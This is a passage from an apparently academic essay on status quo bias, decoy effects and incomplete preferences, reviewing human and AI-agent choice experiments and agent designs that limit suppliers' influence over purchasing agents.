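William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the term "status quo bias" in 1988 for people's tendency to keep what they have. *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025) summarizes their experiments with 486 students and a recent replication by Qinyu Xiao and colleagues. The replication tested four of the original scenarios and found strong support for the bias in three: budget allocation, investment portfolios and college jobs.

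Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou (2021), in *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect*, compared the two influences directly. Each subject chose once between lotteries and then played the chosen lottery for real money. Lottery A had a 25% chance of paying £2, a 25% chance of paying £4 and a 50% chance of paying £6. Lottery B had the same average payoff and a higher top prize, but was riskier. A third lottery was a decoy dominated only by A.

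One group chose between lotteries A and B, and a second chose from all three lotteries. Each member of the third group received an envelope containing a printed card for B, which they could keep or exchange for either of the other two.

| Group | Subjects | Chose A | Chose B | Chose the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74 | 66% | 34% | – |
| A, B and decoy | 78 | 54% | 45% | 1% |
| A, B and decoy, with B as the default | 59 | 37% | 61% | 2% |

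The decoy should have raised A's share, but the share was 12 points lower with the decoy present. This drop could easily be due to chance, since a rough 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 27 points to a gain of 3. Even so, the experiment gives fairly good evidence against a decoy effect of the usual size in this task.

The second and third groups saw the same menu. Between them, the default raised B's share by 16 points and lowered A's by 17, though the p-value for A was 0.059, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The default appears much stronger in a comparison of the first and third groups, where B's share rose from 34% to 61% (p = 0.003), but those groups also differ in whether the decoy was on the menu. The experiment therefore supports a default effect but leaves its size very uncertain.

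As Gerasimou's rule for defaults would predict, most people in the third group kept B even though the menu included a decoy designed to favour A.

They seem to have done so deliberately. Only one person mentioned the convenience of keeping the default. Among those in the third group who gave a usable explanation, 68% said they wanted the largest possible prize or liked risk, compared with 31% in the first group. Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou show that this could be explained by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin's theory, in which people evaluate each lottery by its gains and losses relative to a reference point, here the lottery they already hold. Someone with such preferences may be able to rank every option from any given starting point, so keeping a default isn't by itself evidence of incomplete preferences.

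The results suggest that a supplier gains more from controlling the default than from adding a decoy. The wider evidence is consistent with this, since researchers have replicated status quo bias in several kinds of decision, while the attraction effect depends heavily on how people see the options. But the direct comparison comes from 211 people at one university, each making one low-stakes choice. Only one of the lotteries served as the default, and no group had a default without a decoy.

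Lotteries may also be an unusually hard case for decoys. They produced the smallest gain in the 1982 study. Frederick and colleagues found large effects with gambles, but each of their gambles had one prize and one probability, so people could immediately see that the target was better than the decoy. Each of the St Andrews lotteries had three prizes with separate probabilities. This experiment can't rule out that a decoy would do better against a default if the options were simple.

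### Do incomplete preferences explain these effects?

If people choose inconsistently because they can't compare some options, letting them postpone the choice should make their remaining choices more consistent. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues tested this in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), using two experiments with five headsets. Subjects saw all 26 menus of two or more headsets. One group had to choose from every menu, and the other could instead answer "I'm not choosing now".

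Subjects could lose money by deferring. At the end, the experimenters picked one menu at random for each subject, who then had to make a final choice from it. One subject in four received the headset they chose. If these winners had deferred at that menu, they lost £1 of their £7 payment in the first experiment, or 50p of £8 in the second. If they had picked one headset earlier and now switched to another, they lost £4 or £6.

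The experiments had 282 subjects after exclusions. Of the subjects who had to choose, 57% made choices that fitted a single ranking, compared with 71% of those who could defer. The difference was significant when Costa-Gomes and colleagues pooled the experiments (p = 0.018), but not in either experiment alone. About a third of those who could defer did so at least once, typically at around 12 menus.

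Forcing subjects to choose reduced consistency mainly among those who scored as indecisive on a questionnaire. Among subjects who had to choose, 70% of the most decisive third were fully consistent, compared with 47% of the least decisive third. Among those free to defer, the figures were 72% and 78%. One would expect this pattern if indecisive people had incomplete preferences.

People might also defer to learn more. In the first experiment they could try the headsets before their final choice, so deferring would have been a sensible way to get information. In the second they couldn't, but they deferred about as often. Larger menus also didn't lead to more deferral, which counts against the idea that people were simply overwhelmed.

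Costa-Gomes and colleagues then compared a complete-ranking model with maximally dominant choice, a cautious rule for incomplete preferences under which a person defers unless there is a clear winner. They counted how many of each person's decisions they would have to change for each model to fit perfectly. Maximally dominant choice fitted better for 81% of those who deferred at least once. This comparison is somewhat one-sided, because an agent with a complete ranking never pays to defer, so every deferral counts against that model. Among everyone who was free to defer, the complete ranking fitted better for 71%.

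Gerasimou's experiment with gift cards allows a fairer comparison because subjects could take several bundles from a menu. Someone who is indifferent between two bundles can take both, so a complete ranking with ties can explain more of the data. The experiment can also test a third model, in which people with incomplete preferences take every undominated option. Each of the 273 subjects in the analysis faced 50 menus of two to four bundles. The table shows which model fitted best among people whose choices were within ten decisions of a perfect fit.

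| Best model | Had to choose (138 people) | Could defer (135 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ranking, ties allowed | 46% | 24% |
| Incomplete, takes every undominated option | 9% | 5% |
| Incomplete, waits for a clear winner | 0% | 28% |
| No model within ten decisions | 45% | 42% |

Across both groups, complete preferences fitted best for 35% of people and incomplete preferences for 21%. These fits were very unlikely to be luck, as none of 100,000 simulated people who chose at random came within 17 decisions of any model. But Gerasimou gave all 131 ties between models to the complete ranking, so many of the people counted as having complete preferences would have fitted one of the incomplete models equally well. One reason to favour the complete ranking in a tie is that it has much less freedom to fit the data. If bundles can be ranked equally, six bundles allow 4,683 complete rankings,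 and 209,527 rankings if incomplete ones are allowed too.

The experiment suggests that a substantial minority of people have gaps in their preferences that are stable enough to detect. When people could defer, far more of them waited for a clear winner than accepted any undominated option. This matters to a supplier, who can stop buyers who wait for a clear winner from buying at all by adding an incomparable option, as with the trial package A.

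This does not show that incomplete preferences cause the attraction and compromise effects. Costa-Gomes and colleagues note that their menus contained no identifiable decoys or compromises. An experiment could test this by using costly deferral to identify the pairs a person can't compare, then adding a decoy both to those pairs and to pairs the person can rank. If Gerasimou's model of partially dominant choice is right, the decoy should affect choices only from the pairs the person can't compare.

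Incomplete preferences may be one of several reasons people are susceptible to decoys. *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood et al., 2013) found attraction, compromise and similarity effects in a single perceptual task. People were judging which shape was largest, so incomplete preferences can't explain these effects. (Frederick and colleagues could not replicate the attraction effect, but a later experiment with stars produced one.) People who can't tell which of two shapes is larger need some other way to choose, as do people who can't rank two contracts.

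### Learning from the menu

Another explanation is that people treat the menu as information. Huber and colleagues suggested in 1982 that a person might assume every option on a menu is popular, and so move towards the part of the range where the decoy is. The economist Emir Kamenica developed a formal theory of this kind in *Contextual Inference in Markets* (2008). In his model, some buyers don't know which product suits them, but know that firms design their product lines around what customers want.

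A company may not know how much storage it needs but think its needs are about average. If a supplier offers small, medium and very large plans, the company may infer that the medium plan suits a typical customer. If the supplier drops the very large plan, typical needs are probably lower than the company thought, so the small plan looks better. The company shows the compromise effect even though its preferences are complete and its reasoning is sound.

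Kamenica also showed that a firm may have a reason to sell a "premium loss leader", an expensive product of excessive quality that increases demand for the firm's other goods. E could increase demand for Y in this way, by changing the buyer's beliefs about what it needs. But the purchasing agent's scores never depend on the menu, so E can affect its choice only through the selection rule.

Simonson's design partly tests whether the compromise effect arises because people infer what is normal from the menu. Simonson told students the full range of each attribute across the market, so they could infer less from the options on a particular menu. The compromise effect was still large. However, students who knew that calculators have between 6 and 98 functions didn't know how many functions most buyers want, so they could still have learned something about popularity from the menu.

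The gambles of Frederick and colleagues are harder to explain by inference from the menu. People offered a 28% chance of winning $33 already knew everything relevant about that gamble, yet adding a 28% chance of winning $30 raised the share choosing the $33 gamble from 21% to 37%. Even if people were unsure how much risk to take and looked to the menu for guidance, an obviously worse gamble would be poor guidance. Inference probably explains some context effects in shops, where the range on sale reflects what customers buy, but it is a less convincing explanation for the effects of numerical decoys in a laboratory.

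### Agenda control in a flying club

The best-known experiment on agendas involved a group, a flying club that had to decide in the 1970s which aircraft to buy for its fleet. The members disagreed about the fleet's size and mix. Two of them, Michael Levine and Charles Plott, had information about the members' preferences and helped design the meeting's agenda, a series of votes that each eliminated some of the remaining possibilities. They arranged the questions to lead to the fleet they wanted, and the club chose it.

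A single meeting can't show what a group would have chosen under a different agenda, so Plott and Levine ran laboratory committees in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). They paid each member according to which option won, using different payment schedules for different members, so they knew everyone's ranking. They could then keep the preferences the same and change only the order and wording of the votes. Committees with the same preferences reached different decisions under different agendas.

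To predict the results, Plott and Levine assumed that when a question divides the options into groups, some people vote for the group that contains their favourite, some vote against the group that contains their least favourite, and others compare the average value of each group. Suppose the purchasing agent's slow-growth model had to vote between {X, A} and {Y, D}. X is its favourite of the four and A its least favourite, so it would vote for {X, A} under the first rule and {Y, D} under the second. Under the third, it would vote for {X, A}, which has an average value of 5.25, compared with 3.5 for {Y, D}. People who follow these rules don't consider how the others will vote later, which makes the committee easy to steer.

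Each member in these experiments had complete preferences, but the members disagreed with one another. The committee is thus a reasonable analogue for an agent whose models vote on each decision, but only if a majority of the models is enough, which excludes agents that use strict acceptance. The flying club results therefore provide little evidence about how one person with incomplete preferences would respond to a series of offers, where the supplier's main advantage comes from what the person has already accepted.

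## Experiments with AI agents

Researchers can test AI agents more thoroughly than people because they can show a model the same options thousands of times and change one detail at a time. These tests can reveal two kinds of effect. A menu effect occurs when adding or removing another option changes the choice between X and Y. For example, the purchasing agent might switch from X to Y because the supplier adds D, the pricier version of Y. A presentation effect occurs when the options stay the same but a change in their position, labels or wording changes the choice, as when an agent switches to Y because the supplier calls it a best-seller. The purchasing agent ignores labels because it works only from scores, but a language model reads its options as text. Most of the published evidence concerns presentation effects.

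### Adding options

The most careful test of menu effects used a classification model rather than a shopping agent. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They registered their hypotheses in advance and made 299,463 calls to the model. Each task had a right answer, such as the correct category for a bank customer's message. For each text, they took the right label and Jev's most probable wrong label, then added a third label and measured the change in the odds between the first two.

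Every kind of added label changed the odds by more than the normal variation between identical calls, typically by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7 in either direction. Even an unrelated news topic had an effect, though it received at most 0.1% of the probability. A label similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer and raised the odds of the right one by about 10%. The results were inconsistent with Jev having an attraction effect, in which the similar label would have helped the wrong answer.

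However, the result provides little evidence about dominated decoys. The added labels resembled an existing option but were not inferior versions of it, so they were more like the near-copy Y′ than like D. Rajput and colleagues leave dominated decoys to future work.

The paraphrase test is closer to the problem of near-copies. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label lowered Jev's average probability for the right label only from 65.6% to 64.0%. A model that scored each label separately and rescaled the scores to add up to 100% would have cut it to about 49%. Kev-4B, a smaller model that works this way, came close to that prediction. A supplier could therefore lower a rival's chance of being chosen by adding copies of its own option if the agent used Kev-4B, but would gain little from a single copy if the agent used Jev.

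Long lists had larger effects. With 255 options, the typical shift multiplied or divided the odds by 2.8, and when the extra labels came from unrelated subjects, Jev's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.4%. Rajput and colleagues made the scores almost independent of the list by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label, but this lowered Jev's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points.

Evidence on dominated decoys comes mainly from older models. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) adapted the 1982 experiment by Huber and colleagues for language models. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on choices among job candidates. Both models showed the attraction effect, though GPT-4 did not show it in the initial experiment for a mechanical engineering job. GPT-4 also showed strong signs of a compromise effect, while the signs in GPT-3.5 were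 less clear.

According to *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), Bösch found in 2025 that decoys also influence agents that shop through a graphical interface. The effect is therefore less likely to depend on presenting qualifications in a neat table, but the leading models of late 2026 may not show it.

Larger menus don't necessarily overturn a model's preferences. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models book hotels in New York, using 3,600 tasks with two or three options each. The models' relative sensitivity to price was similar with two options and with three. In a follow-up, Kireyev used several models' choices from pairs to predict their picks from five-option menus, and was right 42% to 52% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. But each menu contained a fresh selection of hotels, so these experiments couldn't detect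 a decoy effect. That would require adding a hotel to a fixed pair and checking whether the choice between the original two changed.

In a simulated market, AI assistants got worse results for customers when they saw longer lists of search results. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) had assistants find restaurants and contractors for customers who wanted particular items and amenities. An assistant could search, message businesses, receive proposals and pay. The experimenters measured success by the value to the customer of an order that met every requirement, minus the price. When they raised the number of search results in the restaurant market from 3 to 100, this measure fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

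An agent that compared every option on this single measure could not do worse by seeing more of them. The assistants did worse with more options because most contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. The proofs about what a supplier can achieve by adding options assume that the agent examines the whole menu. If it doesn't, the supplier may not need a well-designed decoy, because it can hide the best option among poor ones.

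### Which offer comes first

Bansal and colleagues also found that assistants strongly favoured whichever business sent a proposal first. The assistants accepted the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never accepted the third. GPT-4.1 was the least affected. When hiring contractors, it accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

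An agent that follows strict acceptance behaves this way if its first purchase ends the process. An agent with a complete ranking would do the same if it stopped at the first satisfactory offer, so incomplete preferences aren't needed to explain the behavior. Stopping early is harmless when the later offers are no better, but it can let a supplier gain more by answering quickly than by improving its product.

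List position mattered much less in this market. The experimenters listed three identical businesses in different orders, and GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, picked the business listed third 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors.

Other shopping tests found larger position effects. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) reports that, in the ACES shopping benchmark, agents using Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini chose products from the top half of the page 77% of the time. In Kireyev's experiment, five of the 28 models, all small and with downloadable weights, took the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time, almost regardless of price or quality. Whoever set the order of the list would almost entirely control these models' bookings.

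Order also matters more when the options' attributes differ less. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 models in over 80,000 trials. In each trial, an agent compared two products in an online shop and put one in the basket. In one version, the products had their original prices and ratings. In another, the experimenters selected pairs with equal ratings and made their prices equal. Viewing order had a larger effect when prices and ratings were equal for 14 of the 17 models, and most of the significant effects favoured the product the agent viewed second.

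| Chooser | Viewed first | Higher rating | Lower price | Promotional message | Viewed first, ratings and prices equal | Promotional message, ratings and prices equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +17 | +62 | +25 | +13 | −5 | +53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9 | +47 | +33 | +37 | −24 | +56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2 | +49 | +34 | +31 | −47 | +56 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +89 | +3 | −1 | +1 | +93 | 0 |
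| People | +4 | +5 | +9 | +10 | – | – |

The figures are percentage-point changes in the chance of choosing a product. The human figures come from 30 people who made 50 choices each, and only the effect of the promotional message was statistically significant, so the contrast with people is large but imprecise. A strong response to ratings is not necessarily a fault, since an agent with no other instructions may do well to buy the better-rated product. Gemini's response to order when ratings and prices are equal is harder to defend, although it may do the buyer little harm if the products are about equally good.

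### Labels, defaults and wording

The promotional messages in the table were single sentences, such as "This product is a best seller!" The most effective one called the product a top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site. In six of the models, Cherep and colleagues also gave the agent information about the customer. Telling it that the customer distrusted experts almost eliminated the effect of the messages, while telling it that the customer valued expert recommendations made it follow the messages almost every time. The models tended to choose based on one stated preference instead of weighing it against price and quality.

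The value of such a message to a seller depends on how much more the agent will pay because of it. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured this directly. They showed a model two otherwise matched products, added a message to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. They alternated which product came first and which carried the message. The main dataset covers seven models, two product categories and 113,472 trials.

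Telling GPT-4o that a pair of headphones was the best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers, offset a price increase of 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 pair. An expert recommendation offset an increase of 19.8%. "Only a few left in stock" offset just 1.6%, although GPT-4o chose the product described as scarce 95% of the time when the prices were equal. A message that nearly always gets a product chosen at equal prices may therefore let the seller charge almost nothing extra.

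Models differed widely. The expert recommendation was worth 1.6% for Claude Sonnet and 14.0% for Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o would pay 22.3% more for a product described as one that 9 out of 10 buyers keep than for one that 1 in 10 buyers returns, while Llama-3.3-70B valued these equivalent descriptions equally. Buecheler and colleagues also tested Jev, for which the expert recommendation was worth only 1.5%. The strongest popularity claim, which mentioned 100,000 customers, was worth 15.4%.

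The same method measures, in price terms, the value of the first position in the list, which the platform usually controls. That position was worth at most 3.2% for the models that responded strongly to price, 14.0% for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% for Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B. These percentages are rough because each category had only six product pairs, and rewording the task changed the value of the strongest messages by up to about 8 percentage points.

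Cherep (2026) reported in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, that models were far more responsive than people to defaults, suggestions and other nudges. Models trained to reason at length sometimes came closer to human levels, but they required considerable computation.

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, by Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), reports an experiment in which eight models, including GPT-4o, o3-Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, played a game that people had played in an earlier study. The player chooses one of several baskets of prizes and can spend points to see how many of each prize a basket contains. In the default condition, the game starts by offering the basket with the most prizes, which the player can accept or decline.

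People chose that basket 51% of the time when it wasn't offered as the default and 88% of the time when it was. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-Mini chose it almost every time it was offered, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro behaved much like people. Accepting the default was usually sensible. With it, GPT-4o Mini's average score rose from 143 points to 180, while people's rose from 161 to 175.

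In another condition, the game suggested a randomly selected basket at the start. People took it 37% of the time, while the models took it between 62% and 99%. The models averaged between 137 and 159 points, compared with 172 for people. So a model that readily accepts suggestions can do better than people when the suggestions are helpful and worse when they aren't.

A third condition combined a presentation effect with a menu change. After the player chose a basket, the game added a new one and recommended it. People switched 34% of the time. Most models switched more often, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-Mini switched only 13% and 15% of the time. The models sometimes switched to a worse basket, which an agent with accurate scores and strict acceptance would never do.

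A platform can also influence an agent by choosing what to ask the customer. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) simulated 40 cases. The agent picked a sponsored product in 40% of them after a neutral question and in 70% after a question targeted to favour that product. The targeted question made the outcome worse in 12 cases and better in none. The platform changed what the agent knew about the customer's preferences without changing the menu. In the storage example, this would mean influencing which models the agent considers plausible.

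An agent's weaknesses may be hard to predict from its owner's, even if the agent is a "digital twin" built to imitate the owner. A decoy that works on the owner might fail on the twin, and the reverse is also possible. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built such twins by giving a language model each person's answers to over 500 questions, then compared the twins with the same people in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged only 0.20, and the twins tended to be more rational than people. In an earlier test, twins from the same dataset reproduced only about half the experimental effects found in people.

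### Why these effects don't reveal incomplete preferences

An agent with complete preferences can show a menu effect. It may treat the menu as evidence about the products, as in Kamenica's theory, or use a decoy as a reference point, as in the model of Ok and colleagues. Jev's results test preferences even less directly, because its task was to find the right label.

Presentation effects are also poor evidence of incomplete preferences. An agent that always takes the first option reveals nothing about how it compares the options. One that pays more for a "best seller" may have a complete ranking of the products and treat popularity as a sign of quality. Even the large order effects for products with equal ratings and prices could occur because the agent is indifferent between them, so that any small consideration can decide its choice.

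Wording can also change how a model trades one attribute against another. When Kireyev asked Phi-4 Mini to reason before answering, the amount it would pay for an extra point in a hotel's review score fell from $1,020 to $147. Gemma2 9B's figure rose from $70 to $215 when the prompt described a client. In the storage contract example, this would be like the prompt changing the weight on slow growth. This could happen because the model has no settled weight of its own, or because it has a complete ranking that depends on the situation the prompt describes.

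Inconsistent choices are a more promising sign, but they have other explanations too. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models compare every pair from sets of 50 items, varying the wording, labels and order. Many of the choices formed cycles. When GPT-OSS 20B had to decide whom a driverless car should sacrifice, it picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. Random errors around a single ranking could not account for the pattern. For many combinations of model and task, a mixture of several rankings predicted the choices better than a single ranking did.

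Chawla and colleagues found mixtures of rankings, which look much like sets of plausible models, even for factual questions. Qwen 2.5 14B's answers about which of two US cities has more people fit a mixture of about three rankings. Cities have a correct ranking by population, so these inconsistencies must be mistakes. The models also had to pick one item from every pair, so they had no way to show that they couldn't compare the two.

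### A test for incompleteness

A better test would be to look for a pair that remains unranked after a small improvement to either option. Suppose an experimenter finds that a model has no settled choice between X (10, 1) and Y (4, 6), then changes the price of X so that both of its scores rise or fall by the same amount. The table shows how often three kinds of agent would choose X.

| Change to both of X's scores | X and Y tied | X and Y incomparable, agent picks at random | Agent follows one model at random each time |
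|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | never | never | never |
| −1 | never | half the time | half the time |
| 0 | half the time | half the time | half the time |
| +1 | always | half the time | half the time |
| +6 | always | always | always |

If X and Y are tied, even the smallest change in price settles the choice. If they are incomparable, the agent could choose either until one dominates the other, which happens when X's scores rise by more than 5 or fall by more than 6. Real models make errors, so the experimenter should look for a wide range of prices over which the share of choices going to each option barely changes. An agent with a noisy complete ranking would instead choose X gradually more often as its price fell.

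The experimenter could vary the prices using the method of Buecheler and colleagues, whose results show why the test needs controls. Llama-3.1-8B took the first option in about 97% of trials. If each contract came first equally often, the model would choose X about half the time at every price, which could look like incomparability. When two products differed only in price, Nova Micro chose the one that cost 10% more in 44% of trials. Such a model would also appear unable to rank X against Y, when in fact it hardly responds to price. Before interpreting the result, the experimenter must check that the model reliably prefers the improved X to the original X, whichever comes first.

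The last two columns of the table are identical, so this test can't distinguish an agent with incomplete preferences from one that follows a different complete ranking each time. Chawla and colleagues' results suggest that some language models may do the latter. An experimenter could separate the two by giving the agent one contract and offering to exchange it for the other at a small fee. An agent that follows strict acceptance would refuse to exchange either contract for the other. An agent that had drawn a complete ranking would pay for the exchange whenever the ranking favoured the other contract by more than the fee.

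If a model refuses to exchange either contract for the other, this wouldn't establish that its preferences are incomplete, because it might simply favour its default. The experimenter should also offer to exchange each contract for an improved version, which an agent that always keeps its default would refuse. Some people with complete preferences count losses more heavily than gains, and they too would refuse the first exchanges but accept the improvements. It would therefore be best to combine the exchanges with the price test.

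The small-improvement argument also assumes that preferences are transitive. If they aren't, an agent might be indifferent between X and Y and still not prefer an improved X to Y. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports that incompleteness and intransitivity appear together in experimental data on choice under uncertainty, and that the standard theories relax only completeness or only transitivity. An experimenter would need to test the model for cycles among other options before treating an unranked pair as a gap in its preferences. None of the experiments described here included both a small-improvement test and a test for cycles.

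### Designs that require agreement

A developer can deliberately build an agent with incomplete preferences. In 2021, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda proposed an agent that learns by imitating a human and keeps several plausible models of that person's behavior. The agent's probability of taking an action is the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it, and it asks the person to decide with whatever probability is left over. It therefore chooses Y if every model assigns Y a probability of 1, but always asks if one model assigns a probability of 1 to X and another assigns it to Y.

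A supplier could do little to exploit disagreement between such an agent's models, as long as the person is available. But the agent copies the person's choices, so if its models agree that a decoy would lead the person to choose Y, the agent chooses Y too.

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different use of plausible models, as a guardrail for another AI system. The guardrail searches for a cautious but plausible hypothesis about the world and blocks an action if the risk of harm under that hypothesis alone is too high. This limits the agent's options but doesn't determine which permitted option it takes, so a decoy or a well-chosen default could still influence its choice.

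Neither proposal included a test in which a supplier added decoys, set the default or chose the order of offers. The closest evidence is the order effect that Cullen and colleagues found in language models trained to choose at random.

A developer might more simply instruct a language model to act only when all its forecasts agree. This depends on the model detecting when they don't. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open model, OSS-120B, a person's ranking of individual items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. In some cases the ranking didn't determine the answer, because neither bundle was at least as good as the other item by item. All four models nearly always chose a bundle anyway, usually the one with the single best item, even when it contained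 only that item and the other bundle contained 20.

The models made different mistakes when judging whether a list of stated preferences implied that one item was better than another. Claude and Gemini often gave a definite answer when none followed, while GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often declared two items incomparable when a chain of preferences connected them. When Hosseini and colleagues offered "not enough information" as a possible answer, Gemini recognized more of the unanswerable cases, but Claude began choosing it for questions that had a definite answer. An agent that relied on a language model to judge dominance could therefore buy a contract when its forecasts disagreed about whether buying was better, or refuse one that was better under every forecast.

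## Designs that limit the supplier's influence

A developer can block most of the supplier's moves with fairly simple rules. However, each rule leaves at least one other move open, and some rules reduce the benefit that the incomplete preferences were meant to provide.

### Deleting dominated contracts

The simplest protection is to delete every dominated contract before applying the selection rule. Adding D to {X, Y} then has no effect, because the rule receives {X, Y} either way. If the agent's software lists S among the contracts, this step deletes S too, so S can no longer affect a rule such as range rescaling.

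The extreme option E and the near-copy Y′ survive the deletion. Under fallback bargaining, either of them still makes the agent pick Y.

The deletion can also leave an agent with no way to decide. Gerasimou's partially dominant choice favours options that dominate something else on the menu, and after the deletion no option does. An agent using the version with deferral would therefore buy nothing from {X, Y, D}, and the company would get (0,0) instead of (4,6).

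The agent should remove unavailable contracts before it deletes dominated ones. Suppose the supplier advertises an improved medium plan worth (5,7) that it can't deliver. If the agent checks dominance first, it deletes Y because the fictitious plan dominates it, then deletes the fictitious plan as unavailable, leaving only X. Ordinary code should also compare the scores, since language models sometimes misjudge dominance.

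### Grouping near-copies

To deal with near-copies, the agent can group similar contracts, choose a group, and then choose within it. If it gives each group an equal chance, it buys X from {X, Y, Y′} half the time, and adding more copies of Y doesn't change that. Berker and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that makes any neutral voting rule (one that ignores candidates' names) choose a group first and then choose within it. The modified rule keeps several properties of the original, such as always electing a candidate who beats every other candidate in a pairwise vote. Groups of clones can overlap, as {X, Y} and {Y, E} do on {X, Y, E}, so the algorithm uses a tree to keep track of them.

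The agent may, however, need a full ranking, perhaps to have a backup when its first choice sells out. Berker and colleagues prove that no ranking method that treats all voters equally can satisfy the same condition. Suppliers may also keep sending copies because they don't realise that copies are useless. Berker and colleagues suggest that similar doubts may explain why US parties hold primaries even for elections under the single transferable vote, which is independent of clones.

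In practice, copies are often not exact clones, and clone-proof rules can fail even for very close ones. *Independence of Approximate Clones* measures how close two candidates are to being clones by the share of voters one would have to remove before all the rest ranked them next to each other. The protection seems to weaken gradually. In data from Scottish local elections, small deliberative juries and figure skating, removing one of two similar candidates changed the winner less often the closer they were to being clones, especially under clone-proof rules. This is less reassuring for an agent with two models, because a single model that ranks another option between the two candidates is half of the agent's voters.

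*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) adapts clone independence to learning from human feedback, and *Independence of Approximate Clones* mentions a definition under which alternatives with similar features count as approximate clones. An agent that groups contracts by similarity needs a cutoff, which a supplier could exploit. Suppose the purchasing agent groups any two contracts whose scores differ by less than 0.5 on each model, and merges groups that share a member. The seller of E could fill the gap between X and Y with a dozen intermediate contracts. This would put X and Y in one group and raise E's chance of being chosen from 1/3 to 1/2.

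### Collecting the offers, or shuffling them

*Agenda Manipulation-Proofness, Stalemates, and Redundant Elicitation in Preference Aggregation* (Vannucci, 2022) distinguishes an agenda's content, the options on it, from its structure, the order in which someone examines them. If an agent collects every offer before comparing any of them, the supplier no longer controls the structure, and the trial package A can no longer foreclose X. Because the undominated set is path independent, the agent can discard dominated offers as they arrive, as long as it keeps all the others.

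The supplier still controls the content, and it may control the default. It can also get around the design by making an offer that expires early. If the short-term plan K (4.1, 1.1) is available only today, the agent must accept or refuse it before seeing Y. The developer could have the agent ignore any offer that doesn't stay open until a closing date set by the buyer, but the company would then sometimes miss a real bargain.

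If the agent has to answer offers one at a time, a random order prevents the supplier from choosing which comes first, but the supplier can still change the odds by adding options. Suppose the agent starts with S and follows strict acceptance. With X and Y on offer, it ends up with each half the time. If the supplier adds D, the agent gets X only when X comes first, so X's chance falls to 1/3. With ten such decoys it falls to 1/12, although the agent never ends up with any of them.

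Permissive acceptance with memory does better here. An agent that takes every offer its rule allows ends with whichever undominated contract comes last, so dominated decoys don't affect the odds. Adding Y′ still lowers X's chance from 1/2 to 1/3. Under either rule, the buyer should draw the order of offers, and only once, because a supplier that can restart the process can keep doing so until it gets an order it likes.

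### Fixing a completion in advance

An agent that fixes a completion before it sees any offers can ignore decoys and the order of offers. For example, with a weight of 0.4 on slow growth, X scores 4.6 and Y scores 5.2, and adding other options changes neither score. The theorem about agents that always pick exactly one option implies that any such agent whose choices satisfy alpha behaves as if it had fixed a completion in advance.

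It matters whether a completion is chosen before or after seeing the menu. Range rescaling in effect chooses one afterward, because adding up the rescaled scores is the same as taking a weighted average in which each model's weight is inversely proportional to the range of its scores on the menu. X ranks above Y only if the weight on slow growth is more than 5/11 (about 0.455).

| Menu | Range if slow | Range if fast | Weight on slow growth | Choice |
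|---|---|---|---|---|
| {X, Y} | 6 | 5 | 0.455 | X or Y |
| {X, Y, D} | 7 | 5 | 0.417 | Y |
| {X, Y, B} | 6 | 5.5 | 0.478 | X |

The supplier controls the weight in the agent's average, because it can add a decoy that widens one of the ranges. An auditor who looked at only one menu would miss this, since the agent maximizes a weighted average on every menu.

A fixed completion removes preference gaps that can be useful. Thornley's shutdown design, for example, depends on the agent having no preference between some outcomes. A weighted average also removes each model's veto. With a weight of 0.4 on the slow-growth model, a contract worth (−50, 100) scores 40 and beats every other option, though it would be a disaster if growth were slow.

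The developer can keep part of the veto by ranking every contract that doesn't dominate S below S, and ordering the contracts above S by their weighted scores. This ranking is still a completion because any contract that dominates one above S also dominates S, so no contract is ranked below one that it dominates. The developer must choose S, or the supplier could exclude contracts by changing S.

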